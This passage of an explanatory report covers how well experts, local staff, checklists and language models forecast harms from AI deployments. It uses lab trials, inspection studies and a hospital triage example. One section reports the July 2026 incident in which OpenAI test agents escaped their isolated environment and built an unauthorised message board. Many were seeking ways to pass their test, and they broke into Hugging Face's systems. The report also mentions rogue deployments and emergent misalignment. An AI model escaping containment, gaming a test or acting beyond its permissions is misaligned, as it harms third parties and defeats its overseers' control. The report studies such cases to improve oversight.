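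Such models also help novices answer written questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models scored 27.7% on the same test, compared with 5.1% for novices with only internet access.

At the laboratory bench, the picture was different. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had the internet alone and half also had language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to forecast how many would complete all three:

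| | Internet only | With language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, too few to establish whether the models helped a little, hurt a little or did nothing. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, which is still well below the median forecast of 27%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports the trial, adds that language models affected how far novices got through the steps, even though few finished.

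Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, but warn that the groups are small. The virologists seem to have misjudged beginners more than they misjudged the models. They expected novices without AI to have a 30% success rate, more than four times the true one, but the gain they expected from AI was about the same as the superforecasters', as far as one can tell from group medians. Expert advice during the trial's design had also made the tasks look easier than they proved. A hospital engineer who knows the triage tool well could similarly overestimate how well a nurse will do on her first night shift.

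*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* cites research in which forecasters also tended to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments, so part of the error in both trials may have nothing to do with AI.

Whether forecasters seem to underestimate or overestimate AI can depend on which outcome is measured. In the survey of 2025 forecasts, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it, and Epoch AI counts the forecast as an underestimate of how much models help non-experts. This doesn't contradict the result of the laboratory trial. A company's rating is a judgement about risk, whereas the trial counted people who completed the work, and the ratings also covered newer models than the trial did.

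### Forecasting behaviour

Neither test scores nor working times show whether a model will lie, cheat or ignore an instruction. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples for a narrow purpose. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that this can make the model misbehave on subjects far removed from the examples, an effect called emergent misalignment that has drawn much attention. Researchers disagree about why it happens. They have tested each explanation on a different mix of models and data, so nobody can yet compare the explanations directly, and a forecaster has no settled theory to apply to a vendor's next update.

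Surprise at the discovery is only weak evidence that experts can't foresee behaviour, because people misremember what they expected and striking results attract more attention. A fair test would use forecasts collected before anyone saw the results and would include cases where nothing went wrong. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* would suit such a test because it measures eight kinds of misbehaviour and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one. Researchers could read descriptions of the training sets and predict which kinds of misbehaviour each would increase. They would first have to agree on a grader, because different graders can measure substantially different amounts of misalignment in the same replies.

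Experts could also forecast the misbehaviour rates that Williams and colleagues predicted by simulation. Researchers could then compare the experts' forecasts with the simulation and the no-change rule.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves to complete a task. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of them were looking for ways to pass their test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The people closest to the system had months of experience with it, so the case gives some idea of what well-placed experts foresaw.

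OpenAI's public risk ratings are of limited help here. The 2023 version of its framework, which Epoch AI describes, rates each area of risk from low to critical. Its ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy both rose above low during 2025, so the company had recognised the danger in general terms. But these ratings don't give the probability that agents will escape from a particular test, so the break-in can't show whether they were right or wrong.

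METR came closer to naming the danger, describing a broad type of event much like the one in July. In February and March 2026 it assessed agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to a secondhand summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (unauthorised operations of their own), but could not protect them well against a determined shutdown. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that the report documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR did not specify a place or date, and "plausibly" is too vague to score.

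OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble well before July. The dates below come from OpenAI and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert that staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
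| 5 July | A security incident following a service failure | OpenAI made repairs, then resumed its evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The decision to resume was in effect a forecast that the repairs would hold. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board by 8 July. The main intrusion into Hugging Face began within days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the intrusion at the time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert.

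OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Those signals are easier to recognise now than they were then, because the table lists only warnings that came before a disaster. If staff had seen 50 similar alerts that year and only one had preceded a break-in, stopping after every alert would have halted 49 harmless evaluations. That might still be worthwhile, but judging it requires a count of the false alarms.

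The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June is the company's own, and outside investigators did not check it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour mainly from 7 to 13 July. METR states that the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents involved in the unauthorised communication at about 1,200. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did.

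One clue did not require anyone to interpret an alert. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

OpenAI could have listed the unsolved tasks in advance and watched them more closely. But it identified this feature only after the event, so the feature needs testing on new cases, as the recall checklist did. The ratio also describes which tasks agents discussed, and discussion is only a step towards harm. Still, the feature is recorded, so a simple checklist could use it in the next evaluation.

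### Ranking deployments

Forecasts of AI capability have been tested more than any other kind. The two trials tested forecasts of average effects, one on working time and the other on laboratory success, but not forecasts of which of several deployments would go wrong. The Hugging Face case can't provide that test, because it is a single event chosen for its outcome, and nobody published a ranking of OpenAI's planned evaluations by how likely each was to cause such an event.

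A company could compare expert forecasts with checklist scores on its own systems. Before each large evaluation or training run, people who know the system would write down the probability that agents will gain access they should not have, and a colleague would record a checklist score from the same information. METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically, and The Decoder reports that METR also wants the most serious cases investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The company could use those logs to score every forecast, including those for runs in which no agent gained such access.

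## When local and tacit knowledge improves on the data

In other fields, people have seldom predicted better than a formula, and extra information doesn't guarantee that they will. In several of the studies that Meehl reviewed in 1954, clinicians had all the data that the equation used, plus more, and still predicted no better.

Even so, a nurse who uses the triage tool every night may know things about it that aren't in the records. Such local knowledge, held by people at or near a deployment, may be partly tacit, meaning that they use it but can't readily put it into words. It is likely to improve on a formula under three conditions. First, the setting must have stable warning signs, and people must find out promptly whether they read those signs correctly. Second, they must see something the records lack. Third, they must have no reason to distort what they report.

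### Learning from feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out when professional intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein had studied the skill of firefighters and other professionals. They expected to disagree but settled on the same account. Skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue reminds a person of a pattern they have met before. A correct hunch is just luck if the cues have no stable relationship to what follows, because there is no useful pattern to remember, or if the person never learns what followed, because they can't tell useful patterns from useless ones.

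In one of their examples, nurses in intensive care units for newborns could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Two researchers, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, asked them about specific cases and identified a range of cues, some of them missing from the nursing and medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a checklist based on adults would have counted them as evidence against infection. A later study confirmed the cues with nurses at a different hospital, and new nurses now learn them in training. Once such cues are written down, a formula can use them too. The example doesn't include how many healthy babies the nurses suspected, so it is better evidence that the cues exist than that the nurses were accurate.

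The hospital group's safety officer gets far less feedback than those nurses did, since she sees about five withdrawals in two years. Suppose 30% of all tools show a warning sign that has no bearing on whether a tool is withdrawn. The sign has a 16% chance of appearing in at least three of the five withdrawn tools, which would make it look at least twice as common among them as among tools in general. If she watches ten unrelated signs like this, one or two will probably mislead her. With 50 withdrawals, such a sign would almost never appear in 60% of the withdrawn tools. A nurse who sees 20 triage scores a shift meets 200 cases in ten shifts, and can learn from them if she hears what happened to the patients.

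Skill at one task may not carry over to another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. A nurse may be able to tell that a triage score doesn't fit the patient in front of her, yet have no special ability to predict whether the group will withdraw the tool within two years. Her confidence in a judgment doesn't show whether she has the skill to make it. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could predict how officer candidates would perform. He still felt sure after results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

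People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often suspected that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected the people he suspected and his predictions came true. A safety officer could be misled in a milder way. If a thorough inspection finds some fault in 80% of tools, her suspicions will seem right about four times out of five, even if she chooses tools at random. To find out whether her suspicions predict faults, she also has to inspect tools she doesn't suspect.

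### Inspectors who choose where to go

An experiment in Gujarat, India, made that comparison for factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants, and assigned the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials.

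Duflo and colleagues report in the 2014 working paper of the same title that the extra visits raised compliance only slightly. The regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and to cite them for violations, but no more likely to identify extreme polluters, such as those emitting five times the permitted level.

When the inspectors chose which plants to visit, half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues modeled how plants and the regulator respond to each other, and used the model to simulate other ways of assigning visits. They estimate that visits chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

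The inspectors evidently knew something useful, but the threefold advantage comes from a simulation, and random choice is easy to beat. In the FDA recall data, choosing only devices that included hardware would have found 2.5 times as many recalled devices as choosing at random. The inspectors may also have relied on pollution readings already on file, which a formula could have used just as well, so the experiment doesn't isolate what they knew from experience. Duflo and colleagues add that the regulator's information about pollution was still poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

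The hospital group could use the same design by reserving three of its 15 inspections for tools drawn at random. The officer could then compare her own choices with the random ones, although collecting enough cases would take several years.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave a famous example of a fact that should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula takes no account of broken legs because too few of the professors in the data had one.

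A professor's broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect on a trip to the cinema is obvious. At the hospital, an equivalent might be that the new blood-pressure monitors send readings to the triage tool in the wrong units. If a nurse reports this, the group should act on it at once, whatever the risk score. A report that the night staff seem uneasy about the tool may also be useful, but unease is common and its link to harm is uncertain, so it belongs on the checklist, where somebody can test it against outcomes.

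People find too many broken legs because every case has something special about it. The psychologist Gordon Allport went further in 1942 and argued that group statistics don't apply to an individual. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, a particular delinquent is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, depending on the pattern of his own life. Meehl agreed that every case is unique, but someone who doesn't know all the causes of a person's behaviour still has to forecast it from what they do know, and the group's record is often the best information they have. The same is true when forecasting the risk of a scan reader with an unusual history.

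According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how well the details fit together, even when the details are flimsy or redundant. An officer who hears a vivid, coherent story about one ward may therefore mistake it for a decisive fact.

How many mistaken exceptions she can make and still beat the formula depends on the decision. Suppose first that she must make yes-or-no forecasts and that the formula is right 90% of the time. Reversing its forecast for a real broken leg gains one correct forecast. Reversing it for an ordinary case loses 0.8 correct forecasts on average, since the formula has a 90% chance of being right and a 10% chance of being wrong. She therefore still does better than the formula if she makes one mistaken exception for each real one, but worse if she makes two.

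Now suppose she is choosing tools to inspect, and the last few on the formula's list of 15 each have an 8% chance of withdrawal. Ordinary tools below the cut-off have a 2% chance, and a tool with a real broken leg has a 60% chance. Replacing one of the last few with such a tool adds 0.52 harmful tools to the list on average, and replacing one with an ordinary tool removes 0.06. She could make eight mistaken swaps for each correct one, and the list would still contain slightly more harmful tools on average.

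The usual warning against exceptions applies much more strongly when an inspector takes a tool off an inspection list than when she adds one. If she drops a tool that has a 20% risk of being harmful because the vendor's engineer reassured her, and replaces it with one that has an 8% risk, the list will include 0.12 fewer harmful tools on average, unless the reassurance was good evidence that the first tool's risk was lower.

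### Neighbours who know whose business will grow

*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) tests more directly whether local people know things that the records lack. The researchers wanted to know which small business owners in the Indian state of Maharashtra would make the best use of extra money. According to J-PAL, they organised people from 1,345 households into 274 groups of about five neighbours, and each person privately answered questions about the others' businesses before a lottery for $100 grants. VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* reports that the researchers then gave the grants to a random third of the entrepreneurs, so they could compare similar businesses with and without the money.

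Grants earned an average of 9.4% a month. Among the entrepreneurs whom their neighbours ranked in the top third, the estimated returns were 24% to 30%. If the thirds were equal in size, the other two-thirds must have averaged between −1% and 2%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the top third.

Some of what the neighbours knew could have been recorded on a form. An earlier draft of *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* compares their rankings with a machine-learning model that predicts returns from the entrepreneurs' recorded traits. The traits were strong predictors, but the rankings added information beyond them. Most studies that compare people with formulas test only which predicts better alone, so they don't measure how much people's judgments add to a formula.

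Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reanalysed the data, found one minor coding error and reproduced the main findings. The findings also held when they treated outliers differently and sorted people into quarters instead of thirds. These results make a mistake in the original analysis less likely, but they can't show whether neighbours elsewhere know as much about each other.

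In *Man vs Machine in Predicting Successful Entrepreneurs*, however, McKenzie and Sansone found no correlation between judges' scores in a Nigerian business plan competition and the businesses' survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. Machine learning may not help much either. In a policy brief, Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026) say that attempts to predict entrepreneurs' success from the information support programmes collect are largely futile, even with modern methods.

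The difference may be due to familiarity, since the neighbours had probably watched each other work for years, while the judges scored plans on paper. But the studies also measured different outcomes, with one looking at the return on a small grant and the other at survival over three years. If familiarity is the explanation, a panel that reads vendors' documents is in a similar position to the Nigerian judges, and the hospital group would learn more from the people who use the tools.

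### When the answer has consequences

Hussam and colleagues also told half of the respondents that their rankings would influence who received grants. These respondents distorted their answers, and an earlier version of the paper (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2016) reports that they favoured family members and close friends. Simple measures, such as paying people for accurate answers and asking them to give their rankings in public, improved accuracy.

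A hospital ward manager may play down the faults of her triage tool, without quite lying, if she knows that calling it dangerous could mean losing a system that saves an hour each shift. Staff who fear that the tool will replace them may exaggerate its faults. Asking more people on the same ward won't help if they all share the same motive.

The group could ask its questions before announcing what the answers will decide. This would probably work only once, because everyone will know what the next questionnaire is for after the first tool is removed from a ward.

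### When local people answer a different question

Honest and well-informed people can still score badly if they are judging a different outcome from the one being measured. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of finding poor households in 640 Indonesian villages. The first used a formula to predict each household's consumption from its assets. In the second, villagers ranked all the households from richest to poorest. The third combined the two. The paper defined poverty as consumption below $2 a day per person, adjusted for local prices.

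By this standard, the villagers' ranking and the hybrid both did somewhat worse than the formula, though the gap was too small to affect poverty significantly under a typical programme. Alatas and colleagues found that village leaders' favouritism towards their friends did not explain the results. The villagers seem to have meant something other than low consumption by "poor". In the 2010 working paper, Alatas and colleagues report that the community methods agreed better with how villagers ranked each other and themselves than with consumption per person. People were also more satisfied when the community chose the recipients.

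Whether the villagers made mistakes depends on whose definition of poverty is right. A survey might classify a family as poor because it spends little this month, while its neighbours might consider it comfortable because it has three healthy adult sons. A government should use the formula if it wants to reach people with low consumption, but it has good reason to ask the community if it wants to help the people their community considers poor.

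Nurses might likewise rank tools by how often they cause trouble on the ward, while the group scores them by withdrawals. Suppose the nurses' ranking has a correlation of 0.6 with trouble on the ward, trouble has a correlation of 0.5 with withdrawals, and the ranking has no other link to withdrawals. The ranking's correlation with withdrawals would then be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The group might conclude that the nurses know little, even though the mismatch between the two outcomes halved the correlation. Defining the harm event precisely would reduce that mismatch.

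### Adding up what patients say

Local knowledge can also come from thousands of people who each know very little. After the CQC's statistical tool failed to predict hospital inspection results, Griffiths and Leaver (2017) tried using patients' comments instead in *Wisdom of patients*. They collected 76,493 reviews from NHS Choices, a government website, and 69,427 from Facebook. They also gathered about 1.3 million tweets and used a trained classifier to pick out the 20,914 that were original feedback about care. The reviews came with ratings of one to five stars, and a second model estimated ratings for the tweets.

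Each hospital's score was its average rating over the 90 days before an inspection. Griffiths and Leaver left out organisations with fewer than ten comments and checked how well the scores predicted the inspectors' verdicts. These are the results if the CQC had inspected the 80 hospitals with the lowest scores:

| Hospitals | Poor rating | Good or outstanding rating | Share with a poor rating |
|---|---|---|---|
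| 80 with the lowest patient scores | 70 | 10 | 87.5% |
| The other 182 | 119 | 63 | 65% |

A random selection of 80 hospitals would have included about 58 with poor ratings, 12 fewer than the patients' scores would have found. A low score flagged 37% of the hospitals with poor ratings (70 of 189) and 14% of the rest (10 of 73). This gives a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a warning occurs for bad cases than for good ones, of 2.7. The CQC's earlier tool had a ratio of 0.9, so its warnings were slightly more common among well-run trusts, though it covered a different set of inspections.

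The scores were less useful for identifying the worst hospitals. The 80 lowest-scoring hospitals included 14 of the 30 rated "inadequate", compared with about 9 expected by chance, and some inadequate hospitals had high scores. Griffiths and Leaver suggest that these hospitals may have had faults that patients rarely see. They also consider less flattering explanations for the scores' overall success. One is that the inspectors may have cared too much about patient satisfaction, in which case the scores and the inspections would miss the same problems.

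Patients in this study supplied observations, which were combined with a simple average, but did not rank the hospitals themselves. The study therefore supports collecting local knowledge but provides no evidence for combining it by human judgment. Griffiths and Leaver recommend using patients' comments alongside figures such as death rates and waiting times, though they did not test how much the comments would add.

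A hospital group would struggle to copy the method for a single AI tool, because a reliable average needs many comments. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, an average of 100 ratings has a standard error of 0.15 stars, but an average of ten has one of 0.47. In Griffiths and Leaver's model, a hospital that scores half a star lower has roughly twice the odds of a poor rating. With ten comments, chance could easily produce a difference that large. Patients may also complain about a note-taker that gets their name wrong, but they can't report a tumour that a scan reader has missed, because they won't know about it.

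### People who noticed AI failures first

For AI, the evidence about local knowledge comes mainly from incidents, which are weaker evidence than experiments. In the July 2026 break-in, for example, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, perhaps simply because an intruder leaves traces in the systems of the company under attack. Hugging Face may well have relied on its own monitoring software, so it had access to different information, and intuition may have played no part.

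OpenAI's staff had local knowledge too. They had seen the agents' message board weeks earlier, but this information had not reached the leaders who handled the July security incident. Local knowledge, whether from a ward or an engineering team, improves a forecast only if the forecaster receives it.

People also reported more than a third of the incidents in the cloud-service analysis that Sidhu and colleagues cite, but those failures had already begun. Noticing a failure early is valuable, but it is easier than predicting which deployment will fail next year.

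As with OpenAI's early alerts, we mostly hear about the warnings that proved right. Suppose staff had complained about 60% of the tools that the hospital group went on to withdraw. If they had also complained about half of the harmless tools, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a complaint raises a tool's risk only from 5% to 6%. If they had complained about just 10% of the harmless tools, the ratio is 6 and a complaint raises the risk to 24%. The group can tell which is the case only if it records every complaint, including those about tools that prove harmless.

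### Applying the conditions to four deployments

The same person may meet the conditions for one question about a deployment but not for another. Developers who work with a coding agent find out within minutes whether its code runs, but they may not learn of a security flaw for months. Even quick feedback can be incomplete. The developers in METR's first trial may have misjudged AI's effect on their speed because they never saw the same task done both with and without AI.

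A hiring filter gives recruiters even less to learn from, because they meet only the candidates it lets through and never find out how well the rejected ones would have done. Rejected applicants know their own qualifications, but each sees only one decision, and a pattern of unfair rejections shows up only when someone compares many cases.

When a frontier model is new, nobody has had time to learn which warning signs matter in use. The developer's staff have seen how it behaves in training and tests, which outsiders have not, but pressure to meet a launch date may bias their judgement.

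| Deployment | Stable signs and prompt feedback? | What might people see that the records lack? | Reasons to distort | What to ask them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage tool in an emergency department | Good for patients who stay, because they get worse within hours. Poor for those sent home | Workarounds, ignored alerts, scores that don't fit the patient | The tool saves time, or threatens jobs | Nurses: which scores looked wrong this week, and why? |
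| Hiring filter | Poor, because nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed | Recruiters see odd shortlists, and applicants see unexplained rejections | Recruiters may want to defend a purchase, and applicants want the job | Both: specific cases, for somebody else to pool and test |
| Coding agent | Good for code that fails at once. Poor for security flaws and time saved | Risky shortcuts, permissions that are too broad, skipped reviews | Developers may not want to lose the tool | Developers: what can the agent reach, and what has it tried to do? |
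| Newly released frontier model | Poor, because it has no history of use and the next version may differ | Staff know of strange behaviour in training, and early users find new uses | Staff face launch pressure, and some users want attention | Staff and users: possible broken legs and new kinds of failure, without relying on their probabilities |

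## Choosing whom to ask

The hospital group can ask nurses, vendors' engineers and patients, who each see part of a deployment. It can also ask people who have never seen its tools, such as academic specialists, professional forecasters and members of the public, or ask a language model. These respondents differ in what they know, what they gain from a particular answer, and how accurate similar respondents have been.

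| Respondents | What they can see | What might bias them | Their record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside specialists | Research and similar cases, rarely the deployment itself | Consulting fees, reputation | Matched skilled forecasters in their own fields, but overrated novices in the laboratory trial |
| Developer's staff | Training, tests and internal logs | Pay, launch dates | No scored forecasts of harm |
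| Site staff | Daily use and workarounds | Time saved, fear for their jobs | Untested for AI, though neighbours in Maharashtra predicted business returns well |
| Affected users | What happens to them | Anger, hope of redress | Untested as forecasters, though patients' ratings helped to identify poor hospitals |
| General public | News and their own use of AI | Little at stake, so little effort | Far less accurate than experts in the 2022 tournament |
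| Skilled forecasters | Public information | Mostly rewards for accuracy | Good on many subjects, but underestimated AI progress |
| Language models | Public text and whatever the question includes | Training choices, wording of the question | Close to professionals on short-term public questions |

None of these groups has a scored record of forecasting which AI deployments will cause harm, so the last column relies on related questions.

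Outside specialists are usually asked about harms with no history, but their answers are hard to check. For example, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert among the 46 whose virology forecasts appeared earlier put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so ten years without one would hardly show which rate was right. The hospital group would probably learn more by asking specialists how a harm could happen and what would give early warning of it.

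### Separating facts from values

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who began studying perceptions of risk in the 1970s, found that experts and the public often rank risks differently partly because they weigh different things, though experts may put the difference down to ignorance. Experts' ratings of a technology's risk tended to follow the expected number of deaths. Lay people's ratings also depended on how unfamiliar the hazard was and how much dread it inspired, for instance because it could kill many people at once. They rated nuclear power as one of the riskiest technologies even though they expected it to kill few people in an ordinary year.

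People can therefore agree on every probability and still rank risks differently. Suppose the safety officer and a panel of patients agree that the triage tool has a 4% chance of seriously delaying someone's treatment next year, and that the note-taker has a 1% chance of leaking psychiatric notes. If the officer considers the two harms equally bad, she will inspect the triage tool first. If the patients consider the leak six times as bad as the delay, they will want her to start with the note-taker, because 1 × 6 is more than 4 × 1. Records of outcomes can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ only on how bad each harm would be.

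The group can separate disagreements about how likely a harm is from disagreements about how bad it would be by asking about each separately. It can then take the probabilities from whoever has predicted most accurately in the past, and give the people who would suffer the harms a large say in how heavily each one is weighted. If the patients put the chance of a leak at 20%, that is a factual claim the group can check against the records of similar tools.

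In a survey published in February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, experts and the public when AI would beat skilled forecasters on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting systems. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The institute announced a near tie five months later, so the public's date now looks the least accurate. Unlike AI enthusiasts, many of those who gave early dates argued that a win for AI would mean little, because the test favours machines.

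### Asking the developer's own staff

Anthropic regularly surveys its staff about its models, although the staff work for a company that wants to release those models. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, already had a section called "Internal model use survey".

The survey became more important in February 2026, when Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how Anthropic ran the survey.

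The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

METR notes, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), that five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this statement.

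Following up only the alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose that 4 of 16 people think the model could replace a researcher and 12 do not, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question. Six people then give an alarming answer, three of them by mistake. If the company questions only those six, it corrects the three mistakes and counts three worried people. It misses the fourth, who gave a reassuring answer by mistake. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

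The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title mentioned "ASL 4", a level on Anthropic's scale of safety precautions. Staff read in its opening that their answers were a main input to "ruling out or in" that level. The table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Staff therefore knew what depended on their answers and could guess which result their employer expected. METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, as its trial with software developers suggested.

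METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. The staff were probably right, but the survey would have produced the same result if they had all put the chance at 40%.

The best case for asking insiders comes from the other material Anthropic shared, which included examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it. METR considered this meaningful further evidence that the risk was low. An outsider can check an example of a mistake more easily than an insider's overall impression, so the hospital group should ask a vendor's engineers for known failures and error logs before asking them for a probability.

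METR recommends letting staff give any percentage, or at least adding an option below 1%. It also recommends neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of how long each had used the model. To guard against another selective follow-up, somebody outside the company could also collect the answers anonymously, question everyone again or a random sample, and publish the original answers beside the revised ones.

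Outside review also has limits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, although it removed nothing. METR wants to restrict this power to redactions in future. A commentary on the company's next report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust that can request an external review had not done so by August 2026.

### Simulated panels of experts

A language model costs much less than a panel of specialists and can be rerun whenever the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had a model simulate five security experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware engineer and a compliance officer, and averaged their estimates. They tested the method on three benchmarks that measure how well AI agents handle cybersecurity tasks. For each prediction, they hid one success rate and gave the simulated panel the remaining scores, with descriptions of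 the agents and tasks.

When GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 simulated the experts, the estimates correlated with the hidden scores at 0.91 to 0.98. They were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points when the average of the other scores was used as the estimate. Each simulated expert also gave a range of plausible values, but these ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals.

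Much of this accuracy depended on knowing which AI agents were involved. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation became negative on two benchmarks. On the third, the correlation within each type of task fell from 0.71 to 0.30. With the names visible, the simulated experts reasoned about which models were stronger. Plenty of public text covers that subject, but probably none describes how the triage tool behaves on a particular ward.

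Benchmark scores are also much easier to predict than harm. The simulated panel had between 19 and 29 comparable scores for each prediction, and the agents on a benchmark all faced the same kinds of task. The hospital group has only a few past withdrawals, and two wards may use the same tool very differently. An error of 5 points is small on a scale from 0 to 100, but it is as large as the difference between a 2% and a 7% risk of withdrawal.

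Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. In one study, two groups of security experts had estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to develop working malware, and their answers differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's answers differed from one group's by an average of 5.0 points. This shows that the model can imitate a panel, but nobody knows the true probabilities, so the model and the panel could both be wrong.

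### Whether models match skilled forecasters

The evidence is stronger for questions about public events. ForecastBench takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, made by Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41, so its accuracy could equal that of superforecasters or differ modestly from it.

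In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare those forecasts with AI forecasts on later questions, and itself says that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also objects that many questions are easy to answer from databases, and that AI systems may be copying the market prices they receive with some questions. An earlier model's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994.

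*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market prices. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price, but both had access to it, so their scores partly reflect information already in the price.

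The institute's own basic models answered the same questions with and without the prediction-market price. They scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and repeating the price scores about 71. No prediction market covers whether a hospital's triage tool will hurt someone, so the score without the price is more relevant to the group. The leading systems may lose less without a price, because they have search tools and other software that these basic models lack.

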